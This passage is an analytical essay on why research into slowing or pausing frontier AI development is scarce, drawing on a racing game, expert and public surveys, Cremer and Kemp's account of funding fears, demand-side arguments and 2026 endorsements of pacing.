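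Many safety researchers have friends at AI companies, and some avoided the subject because they thought campaigning for a slowdown would betray those friends. This common reason is hard to classify because it can reflect a strategic worry that companies will stop listening to safety researchers, or a researcher's worry that companies won't hire them. AI companies employ many safety researchers, so one person can easily have both worries without knowing which matters more.

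### When holding back beats racing

Grace used a simple game to answer the objection that a rival would carry on building. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If there is no danger, building is better whatever the rival does. In a second version, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units.

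| First player's choice | Expected result if the rival builds | Expected result if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The −1 comes from giving up one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten. Each player now does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the other does if it is above 90%. Copying is best in between.

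Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If a disaster means losing 1,000 units instead of ten, copying the other side becomes the best policy once the risk reaches about 1%. Researchers who answered the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a mean probability of 9% that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. At that level of risk, each side's best choice depends on whether it expects the other to hold back, and therefore on whether an agreement can be checked.

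The game assumes that both players agree about the risk, so it doesn't show that a pause is wise. A rival who thinks AI is safe will build regardless, and then the cautious player usually does better by building too. But whether a pause is wise depends on things that researchers could study, so thinking it unwise is a poor reason not to study it. One reader who leaned against slowdowns still recommended Grace's essay for wider attention.

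### Doubts that the work would change anything

Another reader replied that safety was held back mostly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, and less by the speed of development. Someone else worried about campaigning alongside people who oppose AI for unrelated reasons, because it is hard to keep one's own beliefs separate from an ally's.

Grace answered the charge of futility by listing technologies that people had slowed down. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning. These cases show that restraint is possible, but no government feared that falling behind in either technology would lose it a war. Grace also lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which are a closer comparison,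 but she adds that they may not be very useful.

The best reason to doubt that a paper would matter may be that it would come too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, a company would choose its automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. If the forecast is right, companies and governments may make the important decisions before a paper written now gets through peer review. A researcher who believes it therefore has little reason to write an academic paper about a slowdown, despite having a strong reason to want one.

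Many others don't believe in the danger at all, so they are unlikely to study how to postpone it. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks.

In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in the field. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, persuading companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. So these respondents evidently don't think policy work is futile. The questions about types of risk had no separate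 category for slowing down, and one respondent wrote that they would have added one and marked it "much more".

On average, the same respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI will take over against its developers' wishes, the danger that motivates groups such as MIRI. But those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

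Another point of broad agreement in memos written for the summit was that a lack of talent, not money, was holding the field back. If this is true of slowdown research, larger grants would achieve little until more people could do the work. But one commenter complained that most of those invited shared a single outlook, and another listed the circles around MIRI and PauseAI among the groups that did not share it. An attendee thought about half the listed groups were decently represented. Money may also look less scarce to people who already run funded organisations.

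### Fear of losing funding

The best-known account of self-censorship in this field concerns *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which criticised research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) but did not propose slowing AI. Cremer and Kemp argued that this research relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that a highly advanced future could contain enormous value and that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe. They objected that few people hold this view, that its central definitions are vague, and that its recommendations could be dangerous. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic decisions about which risks to take.

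Cremer and Kemp make one point that bears on slowdowns, which is that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential account of existential risk includes a permanent plateau in technology. Researchers who accept this account would consider a permanent halt a catastrophe in itself, though not a pause of a few years. They could be unenthusiastic about slowdown research on principle rather than out of fear.

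Both authors worked at institutes with ties to the donors they discussed. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp was at a Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. In a forum post in December 2021, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and Kemp that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding. She said she and Kemp didn't know whether the warnings were justified. Some readers of the draft had disagreed respectfully and helped improve it, while others had accused the pair of lacking rigour or having bad intentions.

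Cremer's background makes it harder to dismiss her as a hostile outsider. *The good delusion* (2022) says that a German magazine introduced its readers to effective altruism in 2017 by profiling her, then a 22-year-old enthusiast. In her article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". When Griffes (2023) shared the article on a forum for effective altruists, one reader replied that it raised very legitimate concerns and hoped Cremer wouldn't give up on the community.

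In *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a group of anonymous effective altruists wrote that many others probably agreed with much of their criticism but kept quiet because they feared for their careers and their chances of ever getting another grant. They gave the same reason for their own anonymity. Some effective altruists reply that the movement is unusually open to criticism, and that Cremer and Kemp published under their own names.

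Cremer's account is good evidence that people in the field feared losing money, but it doesn't show that a funder punished anyone. The warnings came from colleagues, who may have been wrong about the funders. Social scientists in the study by Moniz and colleagues seem to have made this kind of mistake by overestimating how hostile journals were to null results. Even a mistaken fear stops research, but a funder who wanted the research could reduce the fear by saying so publicly.

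The fear may also not apply to research that proposes slowdowns. Cremer and Kemp challenged the philosophy of the main donors, but a treaty to halt AI development might appeal to some of those donors. Tallinn's money, for example, has supported MIRI. A young researcher who hopes to work at a frontier AI company probably has more to lose from proposing a halt than one who hopes for a grant from SFF.

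A survey could measure self-censorship without asking anyone to admit to it directly. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus "I have dropped a project because its conclusion might cost me a job or a grant." Each person would report only how many statements were true of them. If the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.0, about 20% of people had dropped such a project. Assuming a standard deviation of one statement, the survey would need around 1,600 responses to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, which may be more people than work full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. An ordinary anonymous survey would need far fewer responses, but would depend more on respondents trusting that their answers were anonymous.

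### How fast AI researchers want progress to go

AI Impacts asked only some participants in the 2023 survey about pace, and the 5% who chose "much slower" were about 32 of the 675 who answered. With a group this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%.

The question's wording matters more than the sampling error. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes one of the main objections to a pause, that careful developers will stop while reckless ones continue. Some of the 35% who preferred slower progress may therefore oppose every slowdown that governments could realistically arrange. The figure is a better measure of how many would welcome slower progress than of support for a particular policy.

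AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives results from 2024, including how fast respondents expected progress to be. Researchers who expect fast progress don't necessarily want it. A researcher who learns that advanced AI is coming sooner may want to slow it down or may conclude that it is too late to try.

The newest figures come from a much smaller survey. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online in October 2026, and almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This is probably the same survey, and if so,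 more than 10% wanted to stop development.

With 103 answers, the true share behind "almost 40%" could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, so the survey doesn't establish that opinion has changed since 2023. The question was also different, and people with strong views may be more likely to answer a news site. The survey is better evidence that people can want a slowdown without being pessimistic about AI. Only 29% of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on humanity in the long run, so at least about a tenth wanted a slowdown without expecting that harm.

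Papers from 2025 are best compared with researchers' opinions in 2023 or 2024, while the October 2026 survey is a better guide to what conferences might receive in 2027. Most people never write a paper about their political preferences. In 2023, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower progress. If both groups were equally likely to write papers arguing for their views, there would be about nine papers arguing for a slowdown for every ten arguing for acceleration.

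This comparison has a serious weakness, because researchers who want faster progress can contribute by building better systems, without writing papers that argue for it. Even a completely fair field might therefore produce more papers on slowing down than on speeding up.

### The argument from demand

Some defenders of the present balance say that researchers study what their readers want. Officials preparing rules on safety tests need to know which tests work, companies need methods their engineers can apply before the next release, and foundations want to pay for results that somebody will use. Researchers who want to be useful therefore choose these subjects, and few write about halting development because nobody with the power to halt it has asked how. On this account, slowdown research could be scarce even if everyone involved were indifferent to its conclusions.

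The public does seem to want slower progress. Çelebi (2026), in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, reports a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which 51% also said that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. But answering a poll takes almost no effort, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without caring enough to change their vote. The public also doesn't commission much research.

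The people closest to AI policy often disagree with the public. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, 73% of US experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the job market, compared with 23% of the public. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. A voter could, without contradiction, want AI to slow down and doubt that the federal government should be in charge of slowing it.

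Some specialists share the public's unease. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of US national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This suggests that research on slowing down has an audience. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, supported the survey, so it warrants the same caution as company-funded work. Former officials can also speak more freely than those who now decide what the government funds.

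Government requests show less demand for this research. The US changes at NSF and NIST favoured American competitiveness, and the UK's Alignment Project funds work on controlling advanced AI. As described, neither government's programme includes research on how to run a pause. The argument from low demand is therefore right about what these governments have funded, but it doesn't explain why they fund so little research that many voters and specialists seem to want.

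Companies may be part of the explanation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, started from the concern that a few powerful voices dominate public debate. Officials rely on AI companies for information about what the technology can do, and private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, which gives any government a reason to avoid disruption. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that what decision-makers believe about AI matters as much as what the models can do. If companies help form those beliefs, they also influence officials' demand for this research.

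Governments of countries without frontier AI companies hear less from domestic developers and would lose less from a halt. If they requested more slowdown research than other governments, that would suggest that companies reduce demand in the countries where they are based. Fewer requests would be harder to interpret, because these governments also have less to slow down. The Astralis call for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do might produce some relevant cases.

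Demand also depends on what research already exists. An official who has never heard of a way to verify a pause won't ask for a better one. MIRI's list of 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban gives officials something to ask about, whether or not anyone requested it. Counting funders among the readers also makes the argument from low demand circular, because a foundation that refuses a project for lack of demand is then relying partly on its own lack of interest as evidence.

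### What changed in 2026

Two statements in 2026 made slowing down a mainstream proposal. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Sam Altman also endorsed slower progress. If low demand had been the main obstacle, research on slowdowns should have increased afterwards.

The clearest early signs of interest are Gan's model of a pause and the two other autumn preprints on the speed of AI. Lifland and colleagues also made their November forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the chance of a slowdown now matters to people who mainly study AI capabilities. OpenAI's projects with outside evaluators don't count, because they examine its models and safeguards rather than the pace of development.

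As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the response to Amodei's essay by three preprints. Most position papers written in response would still be waiting for a conference or journal to accept them, and arXiv normally won't post them before then. Grants take even longer. Coefficient Giving's open call had closed months before the essay appeared, and the Astralis call gave newcomers only weeks to respond.

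Even a large rise in papers would not show whether low demand or bias had kept the number down, because demand and the companies' interests changed together. Once the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slower progress, officials and funders had more reason to ask how it could work. Company reviewers also had less reason to block staff papers on the subject, and job applicants had less reason to hide an interest in it.

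The details of a rise in slowdown papers could be more informative than the rise itself. If the papers became more common among staff at companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing, but not at universities or other companies, employers' permission would explain the rise better than demand would. An equal rise everywhere would suggest that demand had grown, though university researchers who hope to work at Anthropic could also have felt freer to write. The papers' content would matter too, because employers now have less reason to object to a paper on how companies could slow down together, but still have as much reason to object to one on closing the companies down.

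How soon papers followed the September essay is another clue. Finished papers that appeared within days would probably have been written beforehand, which would suggest that researchers had been holding them back or struggling to publish them. This inference is stronger for long empirical studies, because an economic model can take only weeks to write.

If slowdown research has not grown by the end of 2027, that would count against both explanations, because readers would have wanted it and company leaders would have approved of at least some of it. The most likely remaining causes would be that few researchers think a slowdown is wise, or that those who do have decided they no longer have time to write papers.
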